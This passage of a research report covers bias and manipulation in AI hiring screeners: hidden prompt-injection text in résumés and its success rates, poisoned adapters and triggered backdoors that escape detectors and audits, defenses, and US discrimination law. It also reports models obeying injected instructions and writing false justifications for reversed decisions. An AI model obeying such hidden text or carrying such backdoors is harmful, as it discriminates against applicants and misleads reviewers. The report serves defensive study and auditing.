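Employers and hospitals often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), using a model they had biased themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 2,000 short sentences so that it recommended calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men in a mental-health crisis. The experiment connects deliberately slanted training data to human decisions, which none of the poisoning studies described earlier did.

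The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man described might turn violent. They assigned each man's race and religion at random, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another.

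One group of participants received no advice. The others saw output from the biased model or an unbiased one, either as a recommended action, such as calling the police, or as a flag indicating only that the model had found a risk of violence.

The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling the police for two groups. The odds are the share of calls where participants called the police divided by the share where they did not. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If participants sent the police to 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they sent them to about 40% of Black men.

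| Advice | Clinicians, Black compared with white men | Clinicians, Muslim men compared with others | Non-experts, Black compared with white men | Non-experts, Muslim men compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios in the middle row differ significantly from 1. Clinicians and non-experts were both fair without advice but became biased when given the model's instructions, so clinical training gave little protection.

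Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment. The published margins of error support this better for Muslim men than for Black men. For Muslim men, the difference between the effects of a recommendation and a flag is statistically significant in both sets of participants. For Black men, the difference could be due to chance, especially among clinicians, where a flag might have had as large an effect as a recommendation.

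The flags may also have kept the model's bias from spreading mainly because people ignored them. A recommendation from the unbiased model to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by about 2.7 among clinicians and 2.9 among non-experts. A flag from the same model multiplied them by 1.6 among clinicians and had no clear effect on non-experts. Flags that people ignore also can't help with a dangerous call. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's, so they may have noticed that the biased model suggested calling the police too often.

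### Résumés and simulated recommendations

The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues produced a stronger effect. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and gave each four tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers included an unqualified fifth candidate to disguise the study's purpose and catch participants who were not paying attention.

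Participants completed the first task without advice. In the others, they saw simulated recommendations. Some were neutral, and some recommended only one racial group. Others had a moderate bias that either matched or reversed the preferences of three real ranking models. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,526 tasks.

Because participants had to choose three people, almost everyone chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the majority was white:

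| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoring white men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoring other men | 25% | 23% |
| Only white men | 90% | 85% |
| Only other men | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, the moderately biased recommendations favored white men about 74% of the time, so participants reproduced the entire bias. With the one-sided recommendations, they moved about 81% of the way from their own choices to the AI's. Participants followed a bias against white men as readily as a bias toward them.

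These percentages are the share of choices with a white majority, not selection rates. At 75%, participants select 87.5% of the qualified white candidates and 62.5% of the others, for an impact ratio of 0.71. At 90%, the rates are about 95% and 55%, and the ratio is 0.58. The task also limits the damage, because even someone who completely follows a one-sided recommendation has to choose a third candidate.

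Participants who thought poorly of the advice still followed it in some conditions, and people with hiring experience did no better than others. But most participants had little such experience, and none faced consequences for a bad choice. The four main candidates were also equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean choosing a weaker one. The experiment is strong evidence that people let an AI decide between equally qualified candidates, but it does not show that they would accept a clearly weaker candidate because an AI recommended it.

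The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because in the paper itself the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

Earlier research does not settle whether human review helps. Wilson and colleagues note that people reduced an AI's bias in some hiring experiments and amplified it in others. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* cites an experiment in which incorrect recommendations about antidepressants made clinicians less accurate than without advice. People seem most likely to follow a biased model when it recommends an action and they have no strong reason to disagree. A poisoned screening model that disadvantages a group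 only in close cases would meet both conditions.

Asking the model for reasons may not help a reviewer much. Roy and colleagues used improper requests to try to make their models reverse decisions. In all 93 cases where a decision changed, the accompanying assessment contained new errors or contradictions. In some, the model wrote that an applicant met requirements when the résumé did not support this. A recruiter could find such an assessment convincing and would have to open the résumé to discover the error.

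### Hidden text in real résumés

Some applicants try to influence a screening model by adding text to their résumés that software reads but people can't see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting company, for such text. The study's program flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%.

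More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid ordinary professional content, most often lists of skills, apparently to match the keywords in a job advertisement. This was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because it contained no instructions. The published shares imply that only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions to the model.

Applicants were hiding keywords before language models became common in hiring. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rate rose as applicants heard about the trick and fell as they heard about the risk of getting caught.

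They call their estimate a conservative lower bound, which is doubtful. Their manual check found that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which lowers the rate to about 0.9%. They also checked 100 unflagged résumés and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of such résumés could still contain some. The true rate could therefore be somewhat lower than 1% or several times higher. The data do not include hiring outcomes, so nobody knows whether the hidden text got any of these applicants an interview.

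### How often the manipulation works

Laboratory results vary widely between models. Mu and colleagues added hidden text to real professional profiles and counted how often a candidate's rating rose. With hidden instructions, the rating rose 83% of the time for GPT-5 and 92% for GPT-5 mini when both used minimal reasoning. When GPT-5 mini reasoned at length before answering, the rate fell to 21%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 8%. At their default settings, models can rate the same résumé differently from one run to the next, so some of the increases counted in the lowest rates may be due to chance.

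Hidden keywords, the trick that real applicants use most, were the least effective. They raised ratings only 7% to 23% of the time in 10 of the 12 model setups, but more than 80% of the time with the two GPT-5 models that did little reasoning. Text that falsely changed the job's requirements worked best in most setups.

Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience to judge a sample of the candidates. All three agreed that 19 were unsuitable. The models rated about 5% of these candidates as a match without manipulation, and 42% on average when the profiles contained hidden text. The sample is small, but the increase is too large to dismiss as ordinary disagreement about borderline applicants.

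Newer models are not reliably safer. In tests by Roy and colleagues, three of the four models often followed instructions hidden in a résumé when nothing marked its text as untrusted, in the worst case about 96% of the time. Adding a warning and specially marking the résumé text greatly reduced how often two models followed the instructions, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow them.

### Who loses, and when it is discrimination

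A manipulator who moves up a ranking pushes other people down it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, using groups of ten invented applicants for a technical support job. They added either a sentence of praise or a direct instruction, neither of which mentioned a new qualification.

When all ten applicants were equally experienced and only one had the instruction in their résumé, that applicant rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the instruction, and nearly vanished with DeepSeek once about 80% did. Honest applicants therefore lose most when manipulation is rare, as it apparently is now.

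In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had only five years. With DeepSeek, a less experienced applicant who added the instruction rose by an average of 6.5 places. The average rank of five people in a group of ten can be no worse than eighth, so this rise puts the applicant between first and second on average. This suggests that weaker candidates overtake stronger ones more regularly than Baxi and colleagues imply when they say it can happen "occasionally". GPT-4o-mini was more resistant, with an average rise of 2.6 places.

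This is cheating, but it isn't discrimination in itself, because the applicant wants to beat every other applicant and the people who lose places may belong to any group. It also differs from data poisoning aimed at a group because the text normally affects only one hiring round.

The trick could lead to unequal results for a protected group if one group used it more often or if models obeyed it more readily in some kinds of résumé. Suppose 1,000 equally good people apply, 500 from each of two groups, and ten people in the first group secure places by cheating. If there are 100 places and the other 90 are filled at random, about 55 people from the first group and 45 from the second succeed. The impact ratio is 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold. If there are only 20 places, the split is about 15 to 5, and the ratio falls to 0.34. Manipulation by as few as 1% of applicants could therefore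 distort hiring for very selective jobs, but only if almost all the manipulators came from one group.

There is little evidence of such a pattern. In the more recent dataset, Zhang and colleagues found somewhat more hidden text among applicants in Asia (1.3%) and Europe (1.2%) than in North America (1.0%). They warn that many things could explain the difference, and the résumés they studied contained no names or other personal details that would let them study race or sex.

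A similar imbalance can arise without hidden text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes simulations in which a model chose four of ten candidates from summaries of their résumés. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model each favored summaries it had written over those written by people. Applicants who could not afford the right chatbot, or did not know which one the employer used, would be at a disadvantage. Whether this led to a disparity between groups would again depend on who used which tools.

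Injected text can lead to discrimination more directly when someone other than the applicant writes it. Roy and colleagues also tested employees who asked the screening model to override its rules without permission. When the prompt did not specify who could change the rules, the models complied with a request to shortlist an unqualified candidate 65% of the time. A recruiter who used the same weakness to make the model reject qualified applicants from one group would be discriminating deliberately, without changing the model's training data.

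## Defenses, and what they cost the groups they should protect

Defenders can act at every step between the arrival of new data and a decision about a person. They can record where data came from, filter it, inspect or repair the trained model, change what the model reads, and compare its decisions by group. Most of these defenses work much better when the defender already suspects which group is the target. Some also delete text by or about the people they are meant to protect.

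### Records of where data came from

OWASP recommends recording the origin of every dataset and each change to it, vetting data vendors, and keeping old versions so that tampering shows up in a comparison. It also suggests storing text from users in a searchable database instead of training on it, because the owner can then change the text without retraining the model.

Records help most after something has gone wrong. If a screener starts rejecting more older applicants after an update, its owner can look up which data changed, restore the previous version and see whether the increase disappears. This is also one of the few practical ways to tell an attack from inherited bias.

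But a record of where data came from doesn't show whether the source is honest. A hostile recruiter's entries would have an accurate record, and so would stories from a reputable vendor whose own model was biased.

### Filters for suspicious data

One common filter discards the training examples with the highest loss, which are those the model fits worst. The idea is that poison conflicts with what the model already does and so takes longer to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), which introduced the refusal attack SAI, tested this filter on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding half of the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The researchers suspect that the planted refusals had low loss because safety training had already taught the model to refuse.

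Other filters look for unusual records. Recasens and colleagues tested an "isolation forest", which splits the data at random points and flags records that quickly end up alone. They applied it to prompts containing 48 poisoned and 32 honest examples:

| Dataset | Poisoned examples removed | Honest examples removed | Gap between groups in the examples, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 94% | 44% | 84 → 94 points |
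| Compas | 100% | 47% | 36 → 13 points |
| Diabetes | 77% | 53% | 32 → 19 points |
| Thyroid | 88% | 50% | 52 → 43 points |

The filter caught most of the poisoned examples, but it left only 17 to 26 of the 80 examples. On the census data, it even widened the gap. The figures there are consistent with the filter leaving three poisoned records, all of married women with high incomes, and 18 clean ones, only one of them with a high income. It had apparently removed most of the clean high-income records as unusual. The filter also had to learn what "unusual" means from real data, and an organization with only 80 records can't supply much.

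Neither kind of filter is designed for text that looks harmless, such as the stories that Cho and colleagues used to plant stereotypes without mentioning the targeted group. They propose a statistical screen for such text. The defender phrases a suspected stereotype as an instruction *s* and measures how much more likely the instruction makes each text *r*, written in response to request *p*:

shift = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

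If a model wrote the texts under that instruction, the average shift should be unusually large. The screen also calculates the average shift for each of 20 neutral sentences of the same form, including one about volcanoes, and flags the dataset if the instruction's average shift is more than three standard deviations above their mean.

The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets about Muslims and five of six about Black people, but only three of six about poor people and one of six about men as leaders. Cho and colleagues say the screen is more sensitive to biases that transmit more strongly, but their own BBQ results don't fit that explanation. The leadership stereotype raised scores by an average of 13.5 points, more than the stereotypes about poor people (10.7) or Black people (9.5), yet the screen caught it least often. With only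 12 neutral tests, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five.

The defender has to guess the stereotype in advance. The screen also needs a model from the same family as the one that generated the text, because models from other families raised false alarms on neutral data. A company that buys text of unknown origin may not be able to choose the right model.

### What word lists remove

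The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The developers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, deleted every page that contained a word from a list originally written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the deleted pages with those kept and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American Vernacular English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans.

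The list removed much text that it was not meant to remove. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of deleted pages, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those containing the word "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay". Most of these pages did have offensive or sexual content, but the list also removed harmless discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

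The 42% figure is uncertain because a program trained on tweets guessed the dialect of each page. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of AAVE with a background in linguistics checked the same program's guesses. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the program considered at least 90% likely to be AAVE, compared with 45% of those it considered 50% to 60% likely. Many of its mistakes were lists of search terms and names of rappers. If the word list deleted such pages more often than genuine AAVE, the true removal rate is below 42%, but it could also be higher.

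Some evidence doesn't depend on these guesses alone. Deas and colleagues used a different program to look for 17 grammatical features of AAVE, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and every feature was rarer after filtering with the word list. The number of AAVE pages, which they counted using the first program, fell by 37%, while the collection as a whole shrank by about 8%.

### Newer filters

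Developers now rely more on trained classifiers than on word lists, but this has not solved the problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Vernacular English (AAVE), especially in social media posts and song lyrics. Stricter filtering also seems to reduce AAVE's share of whole datasets. AAVE made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered collection and 0.0009% in one restricted to educational text.

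Outsiders often can't check which groups a filter affects. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that developers have often used closed commercial products to detect toxic text. When a filter is available, *AboutMe* (2024) offers a way to study its effects without guessing anyone's dialect. It groups websites by how their owners describe themselves on their "about" pages.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that a model pretrained on text filtered for toxicity produced less toxic text but was also worse at recognizing it. This matters for poisoning because developers use language models to search training data for abuse and to judge whether answers are biased. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies from 2021 in which detoxifying the training data marginalized dialects and mentions of minorities.

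A filter of this kind could even help an attacker. If a training set contains 1,000 genuine documents in AAVE and an attacker adds 50 politely worded ones that portray AAVE speakers as unreliable, the poison makes up 4.8% of the text associated with the dialect. A word list that deleted 42% of the genuine documents and none of the polite ones would raise that share to 7.9%. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes an attack more effective, but it's plausible, since Rose and colleagues found that attacks on classifiers need less poison where there is little clean data to counteract it.

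### Filtering with the group in mind

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. A less drastic option would be group-aware filtering, for example setting a separate threshold for each group so that the filter keeps the same share of harmless text from each.

The developer would need to know which text belongs to which group, and the dialect program's errors show how hard that is. Someone would also have to decide what counts as harmful, and the three native speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues agreed no more often than chance on whether a text was stereotypical. More than a quarter of the AAVE texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, and some come from corporate social media accounts, so keeping more of these texts wouldn't necessarily represent the dialect's speakers better. A filter that is more lenient toward AAVE would also create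 a security problem, because an attacker could write the poison in AAVE.

Recasens and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test. They chose prompt examples from the Compas criminal records so that each group appeared equally often, with 30% of the examples poisoned. The gap in predictions between Black defendants and others narrowed for all three models, from 32 to 25 points, from 27 to 15 and from 43 to 41. But the equal opportunity difference, which here compares only people who did reoffend, widened for all three, from 29 to 34 points, from 13 to 22 and from 39 to 46. Each increase could be due to chance, although all three go in the same direction.

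### Inspecting a finished model

A company that downloads an adapter can examine its weights, though it can't filter the data used to train it. PEFTGuard is a program trained to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. Al Mamun and colleagues tested it on ten adapters poisoned with SAI, and it classified all ten as clean, even though they had added SAI adapters with other targets to its training data. It flagged every adapter with another type of poison.

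Detectors that monitor a model's internal activity did hardly any better. They averaged 99.5% accuracy on other attacks but scored between 5% and 13% on SAI. The researchers also call the SAI figures accuracy, but their other scores suggest that these are the share of poisoned prompts the detectors caught. The detectors were trained on refusals about men but tested on refusals about Democrats. Without training on the targeted topic, they could not distinguish a planted refusal from normal behavior.

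### Removing a backdoor

Das and colleagues tested two ways of removing planted bias from Llama 2 without knowing what triggers it. CROW retrains the model so that its internal representation of a text changes smoothly from one layer to the next, because backdoors tend to cause sudden jumps. CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged and runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. If the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen uses the trusted model's word instead.

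CROW and CleanGen both reduced the bias, and CleanGen reduced it more. Under the most effective attack, which used text written by GPT-4, the model's output was still strongly negative after CROW. CROW also substantially lowered scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU. CleanGen preserved those scores, but it requires two language models in memory at once and doubles the computation.

After two of the attacks meant to make the model more positive about a topic, CROW left the model more negative than it was originally. One of those attacks had already made the model slightly more negative, so CROW may have caused only part of the shift. Still, an employer who repaired a screener that favored one group would have to check that it wasn't now biased against that group.

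CleanGen's result would probably be worse in a real company. The researchers made the poisoned models from Llama 2 and used the original Llama 2 as the trusted model, and MMLU doesn't test any special skill. A company usually downloads an adapter because it can do something the original model can't, such as judging résumés in a certain format. CleanGen might flag output that depends on that skill and overwrite it. It also can't make the output fairer than the trusted model's, which has inherited biases. None of the targets was a group of people, so it isn't known how well either method removes prejudice against a protected group.

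### Varied retrieval

When the poison is in a document store, the defender can make the search less predictable. Wang and colleagues ran several slightly and randomly altered versions of each query and combined the results, so that a document designed to match one exact query would come up less reliably. The system then checked the retrieved documents for bias, wrote an instruction asking the model for a balanced answer, generated several answers and chose the fairest.

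The table shows the share of stereotyped answers to BBQ questions about gender. The researchers do not give the undefended rates in these results, so the first column of figures is calculated from their reported improvements.

| Model and question type | No defense | Varied retrieval only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, positive | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, negative | 50% | 20% | 0% |
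| DeepSeek-R1, positive | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, negative | 100% | 63% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, positive | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, negative | 92% | 44% | 67% |
| Llama 3, positive | 92% | 45% | 67% |
| Llama 3, negative | 82% | 56% | 50% |

With both stages, the rate was lower than without a defense in all eight cases, but in two of them the result was worse than with varied retrieval alone. The rates seem to be based on about a dozen answers or fewer (7/11 and 5/6, for example), so two or three answers could account for many of the differences.

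The starting rates are also odd. Most are higher than in the paper's attack results, but GPT-4o-mini's are lower and match those for the simpler attack that only planted documents. The defense may therefore have been tested against the weaker attack, at least for that model. Varied retrieval seems promising, but these results don't establish how much protection it gives.

### Corrections in the prompt

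An organization that generates synthetic records can adjust the examples in its prompt or add an instruction to be fair. Recasens and colleagues tested several such corrections with 30% of the examples poisoned. Fair-SPD was the most reliable. It deletes examples one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduces the gap between groups, and stops when the gap is two points or less.

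For Granite on the Compas records, Fair-SPD cut the gap in later predictions from 32 to 12 points. But deleting the same number of examples at random cut it to 16, so much of the benefit may have come from giving the model fewer examples to imitate.

Improving one measure of fairness can worsen another. With Qwen on the census data, Fair-SPD reduced the gap in predicted high incomes from 12 points to 1, but the equal opportunity difference rose from 9 points to 36. To see how this can happen, suppose 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men have high incomes, and a classifier predicts a high income for 20 people in each group. The demographic parity difference is zero. But the classifier can identify all 10 high-earning women and at most 20 of the 30 high-earning men. If it identifies that many of each, the equal opportunity difference is 33 points.

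With Qwen on the Compas records, the fairness instruction appeared to give the best result of all on fairness, but it left the classifier with an F1 score worse than random guessing. The gap in predictions fell from 43 to 5 points and the equal opportunity difference from 39 to 2, while the F1 score fell from about 0.56 to 0.39. A classifier that puts nearly everyone in the same category scores about that low and also treats all groups alike, so an auditor who checked only fairness would approve it.

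### A paired audit

Testers can compare outcomes by group without knowing how an attack works. In a paired audit, the tester gives the model two copies of the same file that differ only in the applicant's group, signaled for instance by a first name, and compares the decisions. Al Mamun and colleagues measured their own résumé attack this way.

Pairs in which both copies get the same answer don't contribute to the gap. If *b* is the share of pairs in which only the first group's copy is selected, and *c* is the share in which only the second group's copy is, then:

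gap g = b − c

share of pairs with different answers d = b + c

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × d ÷ g²

The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on how often changing the group changes the answer in either direction:

| Pairs with different answers | Pairs needed for a 5-point gap | Pairs needed for a 2-point gap |
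|---|---|---|
| 5% | 157 | about 980 |
| 10% | 314 | about 1,960 |
| 15% | 471 | about 2,940 |
| 20% | 628 | about 3,930 |

The third row is a realistic starting point, since swapping names changed 15% of Llama 3.1's answers in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. At that rate, the auditor would expect the answers to differ in about 71 of 471 pairs. With a 5-point gap, about 47 of those should favor one group and 24 the other. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

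Using the same files for both groups saves a lot of work. If the auditor compared different applicants instead, and the tool selected 20% of one group and 15% of the other, the auditor would need about 900 people from each group to detect the same gap.

Some answers change between runs at random, regardless of the group, so the auditor should run some unchanged files twice to see how often this happens. Testing many groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten separate comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the number of pairs needed for each comparison from 471 to about 800.

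A paired audit could have caught the résumé attack, which the weight scanner and the activity detectors are poorly equipped to find. The gap was 25 points, so fewer than 40 pairs would have been enough. But the auditor would have had to think of swapping universities, because an audit that changed only first names would have found nothing.

### Why a secret trigger escapes

The audit works on SAI because the group itself sets off the refusal. If a backdoor also needs a secret trigger, every audit file without the trigger gets a normal answer. OWASP warns that this makes such backdoors hard to test for. In Luo and Shu's skin-lesion experiment, the finished LLaVA model showed almost no gap without the trigger.

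If a share *t* of the audit files happens to contain the trigger, then:

gap in the audit = t × gap when the trigger is present

If a trigger causes a 30-point gap and appears in one file out of 1,000, the audit would show a gap of 0.03 points, far too small to notice. If the attacker adds the trigger only to chosen files after release, *t* is zero and testing more pairs will not help. The auditor also cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a trigger can also be a pattern in an image or a way of formatting text.

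### Checks after release

If the attacker is using the trigger, real files will contain it, so an employer should keep comparing outcomes by group once the tool is in use. It should count refusals and empty summaries as well as rejections. These comparisons are less precise than a paired audit because real applicants also differ in their qualifications. They need hundreds of people in each group and will miss an attack that targets only a few applicants.

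An employer can combine the two methods by taking real applications that the tool rejected, changing only the applicant's group and running them again. Any trigger is still in the file, but a backdoor that requires both the trigger and the group would not activate, so the applicant's score should jump. Ordinary instability will change some answers too, so a person would have to read the files with the largest jumps. Changing the group is easy if it shows only in a name or a profile field. It is much harder with a dialect, because the auditor would have to rewrite the applicant's text and might remove the trigger.

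## Who is legally responsible when a poisoned system discriminates

Suppose someone poisons an adapter so that a model writes an apology instead of a summary whenever a résumé names a historically Black college, and then shares the adapter online. A vendor builds it into a screening tool without noticing the poison, and an employer uses the tool. As in the earlier invented case, the poisoned tool selects 70 of 500 Black applicants instead of 100, and still selects 100 of the 500 other applicants. One of the 30 people who lost an interview wants to sue, but nobody can identify the attacker.

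As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on discrimination by a deliberately poisoned model. Lawyers would have to apply rules that courts and legislatures wrote for biased managers and unfair tests.

### Intent and effect in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover disability and, for people 40 or older, age. An applicant can bring two kinds of claim. A disparate treatment claim requires proof that an employer intentionally treated someone worse because of a protected trait. A disparate impact claim challenges a seemingly neutral practice, such as a test, that excludes more people from one group without a sufficient business reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in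 1991.

The employer is not liable for disparate treatment just because the attacker intended to harm Black applicants. Courts look at the motives of the managers and agents through whom a company acts, and the attacker is neither. The employer could be liable if a hostile supervisor had poisoned the company's own fine-tuning data. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination based on military service, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor deliberately causes a dismissal that someone else orders. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of co-workers who are not supervisors.

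The applicant could also argue that, because the tool singled out Black colleges, the employer was applying a racial rule regardless of motive. In 1991, the Supreme Court held in *Johnson Controls* that an openly discriminatory policy is disparate treatment even without malice. But the employer in that case had written its policy and knew what was in it, and no court has extended the ruling to a rule hidden in software.

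A disparate-impact claim is more promising because the applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone poisoned anything. Such a claim has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice caused the gap. Here the practice is using the tool, and the impact ratio of 0.70 is below the four-fifths threshold.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. It could defend automated screening in general, but it would struggle to explain why graduates of certain colleges get no summary.
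3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. The same tool without the adapter might qualify, but an employer that removes the adapter as soon as it learns of the problem hasn't refused.

Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for emotional harm only when the discrimination was intentional. If an applicant proves only disparate impact, a court can award lost pay or order the employer to reconsider the application.

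A claim against the attacker is possible in theory. Section 1981, a law from 1866, bans racial discrimination in making contracts and is not limited to employers. It requires intent, which would be easy to show if the attacker could be found.

### What the Workday case has settled so far

The leading American case on AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants are suing a software vendor. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleges that the software inherited bias from its training data, not that anyone poisoned it.

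The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have given it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates. A company that makes spreadsheets is not an agent merely because an employer uses one to sort applicants by age, since the spreadsheet has no role in deciding whom to hire. For the same reason, the site that hosted the poisoned adapter would probably not be liable.

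Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing about unequal results is not the same as intending them.

At the hearing, Judge Lin raised a hypothetical close to the adapter case. A vendor sells employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers lack intent, so unless the vendor is liable as an agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that agency liability exists to close that gap. In the adapter case, however, the vendor doesn't know about the discrimination either, so the gap remains for intentional discrimination. The applicant's realistic claim against both companies is therefore disparate impact.

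In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 bring an age claim together. In March 2026, she held that federal age law allows job applicants, not just existing employees, to bring disparate-impact claims, as HR Dive reported. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss claims under California's civil rights law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this ruling, a vendor's liability in California depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. The applicant in the adapter case could therefore sue a California vendor without first winning against the employer.

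The latest ruling in Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, came on July 6, when Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age decision immediately. On November 10, Workday asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes that could include millions. She is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. These rulings concern whether the claims can go forward, and the court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Workday calls the claims false and told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring.

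The applicant in the adapter case would face arguments like Workday's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. A poisoned adapter might be easier to connect to its victims. Every customer would receive the same adapter, and if the gap appeared only at employers that used it, comparing them with other employers would support the applicant's claim.

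### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The applicant can't expect much help from the federal government. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, supported Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. The next month, the EEOC's chair said the agency would no longer investigate or litigate cases over neutral practices with unequal outcomes, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up such cases in August 2026.

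The Justice Department went further in June 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its Office of Legal Counsel argues that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The office also argues that a practice is unlawful only if its effects suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that courts should presume selection procedures are job related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.

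This reading could help either side in the adapter case. A rule that blanks out the résumés of graduates of Black colleges is completely arbitrary, so the applicant might win even under the narrower test. But the Office of Legal Counsel is concerned with the employer's likely intent, and this employer did not intend to discriminate. If proof that the tool was poisoned removes the suspicion of intent, that proof might be the employer's best defense.

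The opinion does not bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, and that defendants will probably use the department's arguments in court. Former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, rescinding interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. That would remove official guidance on how to measure and justify a gap, but the 1991 statute would stay in force. The applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can then go to court without the agency's support.

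### State and city rules in December 2026

**California** regulations have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, and courts can consider whether a company tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. An employer that never tested the poisoned tool would be in a weaker position than one that tested it carefully and missed the problem.

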